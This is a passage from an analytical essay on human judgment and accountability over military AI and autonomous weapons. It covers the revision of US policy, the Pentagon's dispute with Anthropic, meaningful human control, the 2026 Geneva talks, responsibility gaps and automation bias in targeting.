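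Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a military would learn from monitoring after deployment that its operators had stopped catching errors.

### A rewrite that is due

The directive may soon change. President Trump ordered an update on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It was due by 3 September but hadn't appeared by early December. The memorandum also requires annual reviews after the update. The directive never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper.

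The memorandum doesn't specify what the update should say about human judgment. It calls for the military to adopt AI faster, but also for the technology to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop could satisfy that definition, but so could an engineer who reads the logs the next morning, because the memorandum sets no time limit for the correction.

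Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon what it was doing to prevent a hurried revision of its autonomous weapons policy from harming Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security argued that the definitions needed tightening but not a complete overhaul. Congress could also set its own rules. Versions of the 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

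Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer (C4ISRNET, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

The absence of a human-in-the-loop rule mattered in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company whose Claude model is part of the Maven targeting system. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons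 Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

American law and policy don't require a person to approve every attack, so a contract for "any lawful use" would not by itself exclude fully autonomous weapons. The supplier's terms added a restriction, and the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may do that.

The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. By about 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on C4ISRNET.

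A good argument for the government's position is that elected officials and commanders, unlike companies, answer to the public for how a country fights. Soldiers could also die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle. But a developer may know better than its customers where a model fails, and a contract may be its only way to keep the model from being used for a job it can't do reliably. A public rule on when a person must approve an attack would leave less to private contracts.

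### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The main alternative to the American standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described what it would involve. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the weapon, the situation and the result they want. People should be able to exercise judgment and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable.

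American diplomats objected that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. They also argued that more manual control doesn't always produce the result a commander intended, since a guided missile may hit the right building more reliably than a bomb that a pilot aims by eye. The word "appropriate" allows for such cases, but it also lets a military decide that very little involvement is appropriate.

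The standards can lead to the same result. Suppose a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles for ten minutes, with open sea all around and a sailor ready to switch it off. The captain exercised judgment in choosing the time and place, and many campaigners would accept this as meaningful control.

Suppose a drone searches a town for vehicles for two hours, and its operator can abort an attack but sees each target for only three seconds. A military could call the commander's judgment appropriate because the commander studied the town, tested the drone and set the limits. Under Roff and Moyes's description, the operator's power to abort would count for little, because three seconds is too short to use it well. The commander's planning would also have to provide accurate information about a town that keeps changing.

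The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes and helps develop the laws of war. By its definition, autonomous weapons use sensors to detect features such as heat, shape or movement and compare them with a stored target profile, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains. The person who activates the weapon therefore chooses a type of target but not the particular one it hits.

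In its 2021 position, the Red Cross calls on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on their targets, the situations in which militaries use them, and how long and over what area they operate. It also wants "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The Red Cross would still want weapons that target people banned, no matter how quickly a supervisor could switch them off.

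### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) to make the idea of meaningful human control more precise.

The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack a building, the decision should change when children are there.

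The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

An officer who approves 1,000 recommended targets without looking at them contributes nothing to tracking, because the army would attack the same targets if it replaced the officer with a program that always answered "yes". Whether the attacks respond to the right reasons then depends on the software, the data and the people who prepared them.

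If the software reliably recognized every school and hospital, the system could satisfy tracking even if the officer did nothing. Under this theory, a person in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control and, contrary to what many supporters of human control would expect, may not always be necessary.

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have failed the tracking condition, if officials are right that it resulted from an outdated database entry. The recommendation did not reflect the change in the building's use.

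Whether responsibility can be traced to the officer depends on what the officer knew. An officer who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, has time to check and chooses not to can fairly be held responsible. An officer who was told only that the system was excellent, and who saw only a score, cannot, but responsibility may then lie with a commander who knew the error rate and told the officer to approve the list anyway.

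Sometimes responsibility cannot be traced to anyone, because no single person has the understanding that tracing requires. The developers may know how often the software fails in tests but not how the army uses it, and the commander who knows how it is used may never have seen the tests.

The idea of tracing comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility. A common example is a drunk driver who can no longer control the car but is still responsible, because they chose to drink when sober. An exhausted officer who defers to the machine might likewise be responsible for an earlier choice, such as skipping training. But in the Patriot cases, other people had decided how long crews trained and what they learned.

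The conditions are easier to apply after a mistake than to write into a rule. People disagree about which reasons are relevant. A commander who accepts up to 15 civilian deaths to kill one low-level fighter might claim that a system that respects this limit tracks his reasons, but critics would answer that his reasons are wrong. Tracing requires only one responsible person, so a state might try to satisfy it by naming a well-informed officer who has little influence over the attacks.

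### What states agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The principle isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify which people are responsible.

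In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, Outlook India reports. The group's final report sets out "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the treaty's members to negotiate a binding protocol based on these elements within one year.

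The members held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November. Early on 21 November they agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument. They didn't decide whether it should be binding. The group will make recommendations on that question, and a binding protocol is one option, according to Anews. A protocol would bind the states that joined it, whereas a political declaration would create no legal duties.

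Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

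Such a large majority could not impose an agreement in Geneva, because the convention's members decide by consensus and any of them can block one. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It voted against General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024. The United States has also preferred existing law and non-binding commitments. It supported the 2023 resolution but joined Russia in voting against another in 2025. Treaty supporters reply that general rules leave too much to each military's interpretation, and that new law will be harder to agree on once armies depend on these weapons.

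The duty to verify a target already applies to an officer who approves attacks without looking, so no new treaty is needed to prohibit that. But the duty doesn't specify how many targets one officer may handle, how much evidence the screen must show or how quickly a stop command must work. A treaty could set rules on these matters, or it could require "meaningful human control" and leave the same details open.

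More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), a non-binding, American-led text. The declaration calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias and for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### The responsibility gap

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against such weapons on this basis in *Killer Robots* (2007).

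Sparrow begins with the principle that it is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody responsible for the deaths. He considers who could be responsible for an attack that a highly autonomous weapon chose by itself. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they built it to make choices they couldn't predict. The commander ordered the mission but didn't determine which target the weapon would pick. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap, and Sparrow concludes that it would make using such a weapon unethical.

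One reply is that commanders already accept responsibility for weapons they can't fully control, such as artillery shells that may land in the wrong place. A commander who launches a drone known to misidentify one vehicle in 100 has taken a similar risk. Sparrow considered this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as the weapon's choices depended less on the commander's orders. He was imagining machines much more independent than a missile that matches radar signals against a list, so his argument applies less to many current weapons.

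There is also a gap in individual responsibility. Under the laws of war, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Compensation could help the victims' families, but it may not satisfy people who think someone should face trial.

A supervisor can fairly be held responsible for an attack only if they had a real chance to prevent the harm. Human supervision appeals to governments partly because it seems to close the gap in responsibility by providing a person who could have stopped the attack.

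### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how supervisors can take the blame without having had that chance. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where early explanations focused on operators' mistakes although the design of the systems had made those mistakes more likely.

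The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown fits this description if Hawley's account of the order is right.

A fatal accident in Arizona shows how the law may treat someone who supervises an automated system. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for overseeing its operators inadequately and failing to address automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

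A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road and probably would have had time to brake. But Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, and only she was criminally charged. The term "moral crumple zone" would fit a missile operator with six seconds and no view of the target much better.

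### Is it a crime to believe the computer?

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Automation bias can lead an operator to believe a computer that wrongly labels civilians "hostile", and an operator who believes the label doesn't intend to attack civilians. Under the statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, and the text doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable.

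The outcome might differ if recklessness is enough. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that the crime of attacking civilians covered recklessness but not negligence. Lawyers disagree about whether the same is true at the International Criminal Court, a question the legal scholar Marta Bo examined for autonomous weapons in a 2021 article. The question matters for these weapons because the people who deploy them are more likely to risk hitting civilians than to want to hit them.

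Suppose three operators each approve a strike on a bus that software has labelled a troop carrier. The first sees children getting on the bus before approving the strike, so that operator knows the target is civilian and can't blame the software. The second knows that the software often confuses buses with troop carriers but chooses not to check the available video feed, which could be reckless. The third trusts the label and never thinks about the risk, which is negligent at most, even though all three strikes have the same result.

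Automation bias tends to keep operators from noticing the risk they are taking. Training could change their legal position, because an operator who has learned how often the software is wrong would find it harder to claim ignorance. The same would be true of a commander who had read the test results.

A commander may also escape responsibility. International law can hold commanders responsible for failing to act when they knew or should have known that their troops were committing crimes. But this rule applies only if someone else committed a crime. A weapon can't commit one, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one either. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander was directly guilty, for instance by ordering attacks knowing they would hit civilians.

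| Who might answer | Why | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approved the attack or failed to stop it | May have had too little time or information, or been honestly mistaken |
| Commander | Chose the weapon, its mode and the rules for checking | May not have known how often it failed |
| Developer | Built the system and may know its faults | Didn't choose the target and may have warned the buyer |
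| State | Its forces carried out the attack | Can pay compensation, but nobody goes to prison |

National military law can punish more kinds of failure than the International Criminal Court can. The United States, for example, can punish a service member for negligently failing to perform a duty. That charge is easier to prove against an operator who ignored a clear instruction to check than against the officers who designed a job in which checking was nearly impossible.

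### Does blame make supervisors more careful?

Holding people responsible may prevent some mistakes. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A military could apply this by telling officers that it will ask them to justify a sample of their approvals.

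The threat of punishment would help only if the officers had something to check and time to check it. The people in these flight simulations could read accurate gauges, but an officer may have an outdated target file or too little time during a missile engagement.

Accountability can also push a crew towards firing when it should hold fire. The captain of the USS Stark, who held fire, received a reprimand and retired. Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes, who fired on the airliner, later received the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship. An officer who compared the two could reasonably conclude that firing was safer for a career.
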